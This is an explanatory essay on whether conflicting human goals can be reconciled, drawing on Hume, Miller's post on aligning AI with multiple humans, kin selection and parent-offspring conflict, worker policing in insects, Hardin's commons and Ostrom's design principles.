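# Can Conflicting Human Goals Be Reconciled? Evolution, Scarcity and the Limits of Collective Decision Systems

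## What would it mean for human goals to be irreconcilable?

Human goals conflict when people want things they cannot all have. For example, two heirs may want the same house, or one citizen may think the state should permit assisted dying and another that the state should forbid it. Societies settle such conflicts through collective decision systems, meaning any procedure that turns many people's wishes into one outcome, such as an election, a market, a court, or an AI model that serves many users. Political philosophers have long asked how much conflict these systems can remove, and economists, evolutionary biologists and AI researchers now study the question too.

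The heirs have a conflict of interest because an outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, whatever their moral views. The citizens have a value conflict, a disagreement about what is good or right for everyone. The difference matters because a second house would satisfy the heirs but wouldn't settle the citizens' disagreement.

### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist about collective decisions can argue as follows.

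1. Natural selection built people to favour themselves, their relatives and their allies, so the interests of any two people diverge at least in part. Even a mother and her child differ over how much of her effort the child should get.
2. The things people want, such as land, food, time and rank, are finite, so a larger share for one person often means a smaller share for someone else.
3. A minority of people are antisocial. Some are free riders, who take the benefits of a joint effort without contributing to it, and some want others harmed or deprived for its own sake.
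4. Therefore no voting rule, market, government or AI system can fully reconcile human goals.

The substance of premises 1 and 2 is older than evolutionary biology. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume traced justice, by which he mostly meant the rules of property, to people's selfishness and "confin'd generosity" and to the scarcity around them.

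Hume thought that few people love any other single person more than themselves, but that nearly everyone's affections for others, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. Those affections go first to family and friends, so they can set people against strangers almost as much as selfishness does. He thought this partiality would do little harm if people had nothing worth taking. Peace of mind can't be stolen, and someone who robs another person of health gains no health by it. But possessions can change hands undamaged, and there are never enough of them.

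Eleven years later, in *Of Justice*, Hume tested the account by imagining these conditions away. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to mark off property. Nor would they if everyone cared for strangers as much as for themselves. In a shipwreck or a starving city under siege, people stop respecting property because doing so no longer keeps them alive. A decent man who falls among ruffians must likewise grab the nearest sword. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, and there the rules are useful. Philosophers now call the conditions that make them useful the circumstances of justice, a name that Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, credits to the American philosopher John Rawls.

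Hume accepts the pessimist's premises of selfishness and scarcity but draws the opposite conclusion. Each person can see that he will end up with more if everyone leaves other people's goods alone, so his own greed gives him a reason to hold back as long as the others do. Two men rowing a boat keep time in the same way, without any promise between them. A single just act can still leave the person who performs it poorer, and can even hurt the public, as when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser. Hume claims only that the whole system of just acts leaves every individual better off than he would be if society fell apart.

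Hume's argument is weaker on the antisocial minority. He set envy and revenge aside because they "operate only by intervals" and target particular people, whereas greed is constant and universal. That is an empirical guess, and his own example of ruffians shows its limit, because keeping the rules protects nobody when there are enough ruffians.

Hume also said little about moral disagreement. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, describes how Rawls replaced limited generosity with disagreement about the good, reasoning that the ideals of saints can clash as badly as any selfish interests. Tebble imagines a land of plenty in which one creed requires a certain place of worship, a rival creed requires that only its own be built, and another forbids all such buildings. More building materials would not resolve this conflict, because the creeds' requirements contradict each other.

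### Miller's post and the exchange beneath it

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has made a modern version of the pessimistic argument. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller (2022) addressed AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human wishes. Miller thought they tended to picture either a single user or the whole of humanity threatened by catastrophe, and skipped the cases in between, where a system serves a group whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

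One of Miller's examples is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time, so it has to deal with their conflicts, as butlers and nannies always have.

The other example is a system that gives tactical advice to a US Army platoon. A lieutenant commands three or four squads, each with a sergeant and six to ten soldiers. A few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians are nearby. The Pentagon office that bought the system wants victory with few avoidable casualties, but it is not on the battlefield. The system learns from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who all want to win and survive but have different careers, families and appetites for risk. The ordinary soldiers have their own aims. Treaties and rules of engagement are supposed to protect the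 civilians, but the system may never learn what they want.

In the comments, Miller gave the general argument behind the examples. As long as living things reproduce and compete for finite resources, evolution will keep producing self-interest and therefore some conflict. On this view, full alignment with humanity would require humanity to become a single super-organism without internal conflict. The argument relies only on evolution and scarcity. Antisocial people come up only occasionally in the thread, when one commenter mentions sadists and Miller mentions groups that want humanity to die out.

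A commenter named Charlie replied that the world could still improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving someone who is dying of cancer. Some wishes, such as those for dominance or killing, may never all come true, so Charlie argued that the builders of an AI system should leave those alone and have it do the good things that are possible.

Miller agreed with this in principle but said it doesn't help much in practice, because once an issue becomes politically polarised, people stop agreeing even about improvements. He said that governments put no significant effort into longevity research and that billions of people believe death is natural and good. They might see an AI system that invents regenerative medicine as evil rather than welcome it.

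The answer is weaker than it looks. Miller cites no survey to support the claim about billions of people, and a government may decline to fund a line of research because it has other uses for the money. Someone who thinks mortality is good can also refuse the treatment, and loses only if they mind other people taking it. Miller would have to show how many people would mind. Elsewhere in the same thread, Miller reports a fairly strong consensus across cultures that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. Still, some people do mind how strangers live and die, and they can count a cure as a loss even if it doesn't otherwise affect them.

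### Four meanings of "reconcile"

Charlie and Miller agree on much but reach different verdicts because "reconcile" has several meanings. It can mean full satisfaction, where a system gives everyone all they want; mutual gain, where everyone is better off than they would be without an agreement; acceptance, where everyone accepts the procedure, even those who dislike the result; or compliance, where everyone does what the system requires.

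If reconciling goals means fully satisfying everyone's, the pessimist is trivially right. Two sisters who both want the bigger bedroom are enough to show this, without any appeal to natural selection or sadists. Miller's wording, "perfectly aligned" interests and "full" alignment, sets this standard. Charlie conceded the point at once, and Hume would too, since his rules of property exist because people cannot all have what they want.

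An agreement brings mutual gain if it leaves every party better off than the fallback, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. This is slightly stricter than a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by their own judgment. Hume thought property rules easily met the stricter standard because he took the fallback to be the collapse of society. *The circumstances of justice* (Vanderschraaf, 2006) includes the gap between gain and satisfaction in its definition of justice. The parties have several stable agreements open to them, each of which leaves somebody short of their best result, and they knowingly keep to one that benefits everyone but gives nobody their best result.

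However, this standard may not protect a person who has nothing to offer and no power to resist. Their fallback may be so poor that almost any treatment counts as an improvement, and others may gain nothing by including them. Hume accepted this. He held that if rational creatures too weak to resist us lived among us, we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. Vanderschraaf tried to solve this problem with a model in which helping the vulnerable becomes a settled convention. Robert Sugden argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that such a convention is not mutually advantageous and that, on Hume's theory, it creates only duties of humanity.

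People can accept a way of making decisions even when they dislike the result. Those who lose an election, for example, often still think that the election should decide. One commenter under Miller's post proposed a similar standard for AI, that a system should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of human rights law. The commenter did not mind a government whose values differed from their own, but objected strongly to one that might rationally decide to kill its citizens. Miller's point about polarisation applies most strongly to this kind of acceptance, since people who would gain from a decision can still reject it because of who made it.

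People can obey a rule without accepting it, as a conquered town does, or accept a rule without obeying it, as when a voter supports a tax and then evades it. Estlund separates three things that can keep people to a standard: rules with penalties, conventions that people follow without penalties so long as most others do, and people's own motives. Hume's property scheme begins as a convention, but Hume noticed that it weakens as a society grows, because people in a large nation lose sight of their stake in public order and pursue some nearer gain. A prisoner's dilemma is a harder case, because each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. According to Vanderschraaf, Hume's conditions also hold there, including selfishness and scarcity, yet justice does not arise. A legal system can work without universal compliance, since it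 can tolerate some burglars. The dispute is over how many it can tolerate and what it would take to stop them.

### Two villages and a river

Suppose two villages, Upper and Lower, must divide 10 units of water. Each wants as much as it can get and counts each unit as one point. If Upper's share rises from 6 units to 7, Lower's falls from 4 to 3. This is a constant-sum conflict because whatever one village gains, the other loses, so no division is better for both. Every division that wastes no water is efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. A 10–0 split is therefore as efficient as a 5–5 split.

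Even so, both villages may gain from a deal. Suppose that without one they would fight, foul most of the water and keep 2 units each. Both would then be better off with any division that gives each of them more than 2 units (theorists call these divisions the bargaining range). If Upper could instead seize 7 units on its own and leave Lower with 3, no division would be better for both. The amount of water and the villages' wishes are the same in both cases, and only what each village would get without a deal has changed.

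The villages might also have 10 units of land to divide. A unit of water is worth 2 points to Upper and 1 to Lower, and a unit of land is worth 1 to Upper and 2 to Lower. With equal shares of both goods, each village has 10 + 5 = 15 points. If Upper trades its land for Lower's water, each has 20. Both gain, even though there is no more water or land than before and neither village has become kinder. Neither is fully satisfied, since owning everything would be worth 30 points to either of them.

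They can also still quarrel about terms. If Upper gives up its 5 units of land for only 3 units of water, it ends with 16 points and Lower with 22. Both scores are above 15, but Upper has every reason to hold out for more. The same trade therefore involves both conflict and common interest. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2005) credited Thomas Schelling with turning game theory towards such cases, which include almost all decisions involving several people, and away from games like chess, where the players' interests are directly opposed. The idea is easy to miss. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of class struggle and nuclear strategy who knew that conflict could exist alongside common interest but had assumed, until he read the book, that the two were separable.

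In the final case, Upper values Lower's loss for its own sake. Upper scores an outcome as its own points minus Lower's, or minus twice Lower's if it is more spiteful. Lower still cares only about its own goods, and equal shares are the fallback.

| Division | Upper's own points | Lower's points | Upper's score, mild spite | Upper's score, double spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
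| Full swap | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Upper gets all the water and 1 unit of land | 21 | 18 | 3 | −15 |
| Upper gets all the water and 2 units of land | 22 | 16 | 6 | −10 |

The even swap that pleased two greedy villages gives a mildly spiteful Upper no benefit, and an Upper twice as spiteful would refuse it. Some deals still benefit both villages, but they must favour Upper. Lower can gain less as Upper's spite increases: at double weight Lower can get at most 18 points, and at ten times the weight it gets less than 16. Mutually beneficial deals disappear only when Upper cares about nothing except Lower's loss. The conflict is then constant-sum again, even though there is enough land and water for both villages.

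Spite also changes what Upper will do if the talks fail. Suppose Upper can flood all the land, including its own. Starting from equal shares, flooding would cut Upper from 15 points to 10 and Lower from 15 to 5. A merely greedy village would never do this, but flooding raises a mildly spiteful village's score from 0 to 5. Upper would therefore reject the deal that was worth 3. If land is traded in whole units, Lower must offer a second unit and settle for 16.

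## Why did evolution leave people with conflicting goals?

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when its bearers leave more descendants than their rivals. Even a tendency to help others at one's own expense can still spread if the help goes to relatives, as when parents feed their children or siblings defend one another. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained that relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help them can spread through their offspring.

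### Hamilton's rule and the fight over weaning

According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when *rB* > *C*. *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both carry the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child or full sibling, 1/4 for a half sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. Selection therefore favours an act that leaves the helper with one fewer child only if it gives a full sibling more than two extra children, or a first cousin more than eight.

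So any two people, unless they are identical twins, have different genetic interests. A person's genetic interest is whatever would leave more copies of their genes, whether or not they want it.

In 1974 the American biologist Robert Trivers applied this reasoning to parents and children. A mother is related by 1/2 to each of her children, so selection favours her valuing gains to each of them equally. Suppose a little more care brings a gain to the child she is nursing and a loss to her future children. She benefits from giving it as long as the gain is greater than the loss. The child is related by 1 to itself but only by 1/2 to a full sibling, so it benefits until the loss is twice the gain. If the later children will have a different father, it benefits until the loss is four times the gain.

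For example, suppose each month of nursing reduces the later children's reproductive success by 4 points. The first month adds 9 points to the infant's own success, and each further month adds one point less than the month before. The benefit falls to 4 in the sixth month, so the mother does best to stop there. An infant whose later siblings will be full siblings counts their loss of 4 points as 2 and does best to nurse until the eighth month. With half siblings, it counts the loss as 1 and does best to nurse until the ninth. The interests of mother and infant therefore agree for the first six months and conflict over the next two or three.

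The same arithmetic applies when the children are older. A parent gains whenever one child's help benefits a sibling more than it harms the helper, but the helper gains only if the benefit is more than twice the harm. Parents should therefore want their children to share more than the children want to.

### Pregnancy, mates and rivals

Haig (1993) argued in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* that the conflict starts before birth. Genes active in the fetus benefit when it takes more nutrients than is best for genes active in the mother, so an adaptation on one side favours a counter-adaptation on the other. A placental hormone makes the mother's body respond less to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus, and her body makes more insulin to compensate. On Haig's account, gestational diabetes develops when she cannot make enough. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood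 pressure, may occur when a poorly nourished fetus increases its blood supply.

Some evidence fits this well. The placenta releases large amounts of growth-promoting hormones into the mother's blood, where they have little net effect, as expected if two opposed adaptations had nearly cancelled out. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) examined about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022. The average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but newborn deaths were rarest between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. The average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, but deaths were rarest at 39 to 40 weeks. Both gaps could be compromises between what is best for the child and for the mother.

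The gap in pregnancy length is weak evidence because the median pregnancy lasted 39 weeks, which is within the safest range, and a minority of very early births would lower the average under any theory. The gap in birth weight is stronger evidence because the median baby, at 3,300 grams, was also too light. But limits on the mother's energy supply could also produce that gap. Furness points out that the conflict is naturally limited, too, because a fetus that stays too long endangers itself as well as its mother.

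Some versions of the theory have failed. One held that pregnancy sickness is worst when an embryo of borderline quality signals strongly to avoid rejection. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness*, a review of the field, this version predicts more nausea in pregnancies with less viable embryos, and the data don't show this. The review finds more promise in the idea that nausea is a by-product of a long escalation in fetal hormones.

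Conflict between mates is different because they are usually not close relatives. Their main shared genetic interest is in the children they have together, and each gains if the other does more of the work of raising them. *Robert Trivers* (Vance and Shackelford, 2021) summarises Trivers's theory of parental investment, which predicts that the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates and that the other will compete harder for them. The conflict depends on whether mates could have other partners. If two animals could breed only with each other, anything that reduced one's lifetime offspring would also reduce the other's.

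Rivalry between strangers arises because natural selection depends on relative reproductive success. A gene whose bearers leave three surviving children becomes more common if other people leave two, but less common if they leave four. Taking food or a mate from a competitor can therefore help a person's genes spread both by adding to that person's offspring and by reducing the competitor's.

Pure spite benefits an animal much less often. If three animals compete for one nest site and one of them gets rid of a rival, its chance of getting the site rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If a thousand compete, its chance rises only from 1/1,000 to 1/999, and the other 998 competitors gain just as much without taking the risk.

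*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is about competition among AI systems, but it concludes more generally that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks allows that selection sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants. Biologists have worked out how some of these exceptions arose.

### How selection suppresses conflict

Natural selection can favor genes with conflicting effects even within one human body. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass on one at random, so a gene normally has an even chance of reaching any given child. Some genes bias this process in their own favor. Suppose such a gene reaches 90% of its carrier's offspring but leaves the carrier with a fifth fewer of them. It passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 copies for every 0.5 that an ordinary gene passes on, so it spreads. Once everyone has it, there is no other version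 left for it to replace, and everyone has a fifth fewer offspring than before.

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why this rarely happens. The cheating harms the other genes in the body and brings them no benefit, so a mutation in any of them that disables the cheat will tend to spread. Leigh called these other genes, which vastly outnumber the cheat, a "parliament of genes".

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) modelled the contest between genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, and genes that suppress them. A suppressor spreads if it harms the body less than the distortion does, so only mild distorters persist. Selection also favours distorters with stronger effects, which makes suppression more likely. In the simulations, the majority of genes usually prevailed over the distorters, whatever the size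 of the genome or the mutation rate.

In fruit flies, a set of genes called *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm that carry the rival chromosome, so a male can pass it to all his offspring if nothing stops it. Yet it stays below 10% in wild populations. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed a strong version of it into strains descended from flies in North Carolina. In 74 of the 88 strains that carried its target, fewer than 90% of offspring inherited it (the paper's abstract gives a lower count of strains with suppressors, 52 of 90). Males with one strong suppressor of these genes had about twice as many offspring as males without it, 225 against 104.

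Suppression does not always eliminate cheating genes. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, shows that suppressors can arise close to the cheating gene on the same chromosome, as well as among the majority of genes that gain nothing from the cheating. In the model, nearby suppressors invade faster than distant ones.

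In insect colonies, the conflict is between separate animals. Worker bees, wasps and ants can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related by 0.5 to her own son and by 0.25 to the queen's. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so her workers are related to one another by only 0.3 and to one another's sons by half that, 0.15. Each worker therefore gains by laying her own eggs and destroying those of other workers. Honeybee workers do eat one another's eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

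In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers used Hamilton's rule to work out what share of workers would lay eggs without policing. As more workers lay, fewer are left to do the work and each egg faces more competition, until a worker no longer benefits from switching to laying. In a large colony, this happens when a share (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of the workers lay, where *r* is their relatedness to one another. That share is 14% when *r* is 0.75, as it is for full sisters in these species, and 54% for honeybees.

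Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared these predictions with data on nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much worse worker-laid eggs survive than queen-laid ones. Four of their species show the range.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers able to lay, with a queen | Workers able to lay, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
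| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Among the ten species, those with stricter policing had fewer reproductive workers (a correlation of −0.94). Those with closer kinship had more (0.82), the opposite of what one would expect if kinship alone restrained workers. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, closer kinship was associated with fewer reproductive workers (−0.79). Kinship therefore restrains workers, but policing restrains them more.

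Ten species is a small sample, though the main result held after a correction for shared ancestry. The comparison with queenless colonies is also confounded, because a colony that has lost its queen is dying and a worker who lays eggs there has less to lose.

Biologists have also disputed why workers police. If they do it because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, policing should be rare where the queen mates once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, pointed out that hornet queens usually mate once, but hornet workers still police. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a later comparison of 90 species that did find the predicted pattern. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they are more closely related to other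 workers' sons. Much of the variation is still unexplained.

Insects also have a motive to escape policing. Some stingless bees raised in worker cells develop into miniature queens, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

Close kinship and the suppression of cheats help explain how separate reproducers combined into larger units, changes that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions in evolution. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but it shares almost all its genes with the egg or sperm cells that do. The unity is never complete. Cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, and the cheating chromosomes of fruit flies show that conflict can persist among genes that have been inherited together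 for a very long time.

### Why people cooperate with strangers

People haven't gone through such a transition. The members of a town are mostly unrelated and nearly all of them can have children, yet they cooperate far more than unrelated apes do. Kinship explains why people favour their families, but not why they cooperate so much with people outside them.

One explanation is reciprocity. Suppose the giver of a favour loses *c*, the receiver gains *b*, and the two have a chance *w* of meeting again after each exchange. Two people who keep trading favours do better than someone who takes one favour and never gets another, provided *wb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. Reciprocity works best between two people, because in a large group a member who stops contributing to punish one free rider also punishes everybody else.

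Partner choice can sustain cooperation without repayment between the same two parties. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. The larger fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, and sometimes chase the cheats, which then cheat less. People likewise seek partners with a good reputation, which makes one worth having, but partner choice does little for people nobody wants as a partner.

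Norms may also spread through competition between groups. A group whose customs make people share food, fight together and punish shirkers may grow faster than its neighbours, conquer them, or be copied by them. Newcomers can adopt local customs but not local genes, so groups can stay culturally different even when they intermarry. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a comparison of 15 small-scale societies in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative people more. That fits the theory, but it also fits reciprocity, under which punishment would help too. If the theory is right, it also explains conflict, because norms that help a group outcompete others can make its members generous to each other and brutal to outsiders.

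Researchers disagree about how to explain people's behaviour towards strangers they will never meet again. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer, but proposers often offer half and responders often refuse smaller offers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think it most likely that one-off dealings with anonymous strangers were too rare in human evolution to shape people's responses, so players act as though they had a reputation to protect. Alternatively, inherited norms of fairness may guide players even when their choices have no later consequences. If the first explanation is right, anonymity might slowly reduce cooperation as people learn that nobody is watching. Under the second, cooperation should last as long as the norms do, but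 it may not extend beyond the group that shares them.

### From genetic interests to conscious goals

Genetic interests can conflict even when no one's goals do. The fetus in Haig's account has no goals, and the mother usually wants a healthy baby. If she develops gestational diabetes, she and her doctor will normally agree on treatment that protects both her and the baby, even though the genetic conflict remains.

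People have the desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't set out to reproduce as much as possible. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as carrying out adaptations rather than pursuing fitness. For example, couples use contraception, and adoptive parents devote themselves to unrelated children. Inherited desires can also create conflicts that help nobody pass on their genes, as when two childless colleagues ruin their health competing for a promotion.

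Even where a genetic conflict affects behaviour, the theory predicts little about how. *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict* (Godfray, 1995) reported wide dissatisfaction with how few testable predictions the theory had produced, and considered models of how such conflicts end more promising. In the nursing example, the calculation gives the best stopping point for the mother and for the infant, but it doesn't predict whether the infant will scream for two months or the mother will give in.

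Selection has made some wishes common, such as wanting one's children to do well or one's partner to be faithful. These wishes clash when two people want the same school place or the same partner. How often they clash depends on circumstances as well as genes, so researchers have to study people's actual wishes to find out.

### Can people govern conflicts that evolved?

Honeybee workers have conflicting genetic interests, but fewer than one in a thousand prepares to lay eggs while the queen is alive. This shows that evolved conflicts can be controlled. It doesn't show that human institutions can control them, because the bees' restraint evolved over many generations in response to policing. Animals that change their behaviour within a lifetime provide better evidence. In some ants, aggression from nestmates makes a laying worker's ovaries shrink. Cleaner fish cheat less after being chased,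 and people in experiments cooperate more when others can punish them.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks liken their result to better law enforcement reducing antisocial behaviour in human society. The comparison works for incentives but is a poor model of fairness. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half the female larvae would become queens if they could, but only about 0.01% do. A dominant female meerkat attacks and evicts pregnant subordinates, who usually miscarry. These systems achieve compliance, and often efficiency, without benefiting everyone or requiring anything like consent. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that punishment among people more often limits exploitation and promotes fairness, so human enforcement need not follow the insect pattern.

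Hamilton's rule supports Miller's claim that evolution rules out perfect alignment, at least for any species whose members are not clones. Humans are further from being a super-organism than bees are, but bee colonies and even individual bodies also contain conflict. Both still act together despite it, so a lack of perfect alignment does not show that humanity is unable to do so.

A commenter on *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argued that people needn't stop evolution, only close off its most destructive paths, and predicted that forgiving forms of reciprocity would win in the long run. This is more than the evidence supports, because reciprocity fails when individuals are too unlikely to meet again, and deadly conflict persists even in social species such as bumblebees, which still kill their queens.

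Miller also overstates the importance of continuing evolution. Parents would still favour their own children if selection stopped tomorrow, and any further selection will take many generations to change people, while a legislature can change a law in a year. The dispositions that matter for institutions are the ones people already have. These include a bias towards their own and a readiness to punish cheats, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

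## Does scarcity cause the conflict, and would abundance end it?

The pessimistic argument depends on finite resources as well as evolved self-interest. But a finite resource sets people against each other only when one person's use of it takes something from another. Economists call such resources rival goods. A fish is one, because once a villager eats it, nobody else can. A better knot for mending nets is non-rival, since the villager who invents it loses nothing when her neighbours copy it. People have no reason to fight over the use of a non-rival good such as the light from a lighthouse, though they can still quarrel over who should pay for it.

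Crowding can make a plentiful good scarce. Hume used air as his example of something too plentiful to own. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the American ecologist Hardin (1968) included air among the things that people were ruining because nobody could fence them off. He also recalled his grandfather's belief that a river cleans itself every ten miles, which had been nearly true when few people lived along rivers.

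### The herdsmen and the pasture

Hardin's main example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps everything he earns from it, but the overgrazing harms all the herdsmen, so he bears only a fraction of the damage.

Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 points but takes 20 points from the group in lost grazing, or 2 from each herdsman. The owner gains 8 points overall, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each earns 10 points and loses 20. Everyone is now worse off, yet no herdsman gains by removing his extra cow, because he would give up 10 points to save 2.

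Hardin said such problems have no technical solution, meaning that better science can't solve them without a change in people's values or morality. He worried mainly about population, and thought better crops could only postpone the trouble. He even denied that families have a right to choose their own size. This part of his argument now looks weak, because birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, where governments leave the choice to couples.

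Hardin was less pessimistic than his title suggests. He thought private property could protect a pasture, and that taxes or laws could protect air and water. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and gave parking meters as an example. In a later essay, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he predicted ruin only for an "unmanaged commons" with limited wealth and unlimited desires. The tragedy is therefore the result of scarcity without rules, and the dispute is over who can make rules that work.

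### What Ostrom found

Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of a shared resource could not organise themselves, and that the state or private owners would have to take over. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities had managed without either. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared existing case studies of irrigation, forestry, fishing and herding. She measured success by whether the resource had survived over long periods (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011). The lasting systems had few specific rules in common, but they tended to share eight broader features, which she called design principles.

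Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 later studies relevant to the principles. They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two. The totals below differ because few case studies described every principle.

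| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most of those affected can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
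| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Smaller bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

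Every principle went with success, though for the last one the link fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Some of the cases show how the principles work when supplies run short. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, farmers share irrigation ditches called acequias. In good years each farmer gets water in proportion to the land they own, and owes maintenance work in the same proportion. In dry years the farmers change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive. In one Peruvian system, the farmers water one section of land at a time, which saves water and lets everyone see who is taking it.

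These figures may be inflated, because most of the studies set out to assess Ostrom's principles and the coders deferred to a study's author when they disagreed. But studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly. It is harder to tell whether following the principles causes success. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already failing. Success may also make some of the principles easier to follow, since people are more willing to pay for monitors when there is something left to protect.

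Cox and colleagues were also unsure whether the principles work on a larger scale. Villagers who depend on the same stream for life have strong reasons to cooperate, and some studies found that cooperation weakened as communities became more connected to outside markets. There is some evidence that the principles apply beyond natural resources. ProSocial World (2013) describes case studies in which schools and neighbourhood groups that followed the principles more closely performed better, although the researchers needed additional principles to explain the differences fully.

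The principle about who may use the resource is the most awkward one for the question of whether goals can be reconciled. A community that saves its fishery by keeping outsiders out has settled the conflict among its members, but the outsiders still want fish. At Chilika Lake in the Indian state of Orissa, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete with them in the 1990s. The two sides had no easy way to settle the dispute, and four community members were shot when it turned violent in 1999.

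### Are people more violent where resources are scarce?

In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California*, Allen, Bettinger and colleagues (2016) looked for a link between scarcity and violence in skeletons from about AD 420 to 1720. They used records of 3,939 burials from 127 sites. Archaeologists had checked the skeletons for wounds from arrows and other sharp weapons. The researchers grouped the burials by language-group territory and used satellite estimates of plant growth to judge how much food each territory could supply.

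Sharp-weapon wounds were less common on skeletons from groups that lived where plant growth was higher. Plant growth accounted for about 30% of the variation between groups, and a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.0008). Groups with more complex political systems were no more violent once the researchers allowed for plant growth. Head injuries from blows were not linked to plant growth or political complexity, but people usually survived those, whereas about 94% of the sharp-weapon wounds dated from around the time of death.

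The study compares at most 19 territories, so it is smaller than it looks from the number of burials. It also uses satellite measurements of modern vegetation, although the researchers argue that the ranking of the territories has probably stayed the same. Researchers can't tell from a skeleton whether the dead person was attacking or defending, or whether the killer was a stranger or a neighbour.

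Allen and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve hunger. Foragers may have spread out until people in poor territories ate about as well as people in rich ones. The poor territories would then have been larger, with vaguer borders and neighbours who hardly knew each other. If trespass and misunderstanding caused the killings, clearer boundaries might have prevented more of them than extra food would have.

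*Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 populations around the world and found that scarcity affects farmers and foragers differently. Farmers were most violent where the land was poor and its resources patchy, as the scarcity theory predicts, but foragers were most violent where food was plentiful and evenly spread. The researchers suggest that foragers who can't store wealth fight for status, mates and allies, and that plenty gives them the energy to do so. They treat the Californians as an exception because those foragers stored food and owned it privately, much as farmers do.

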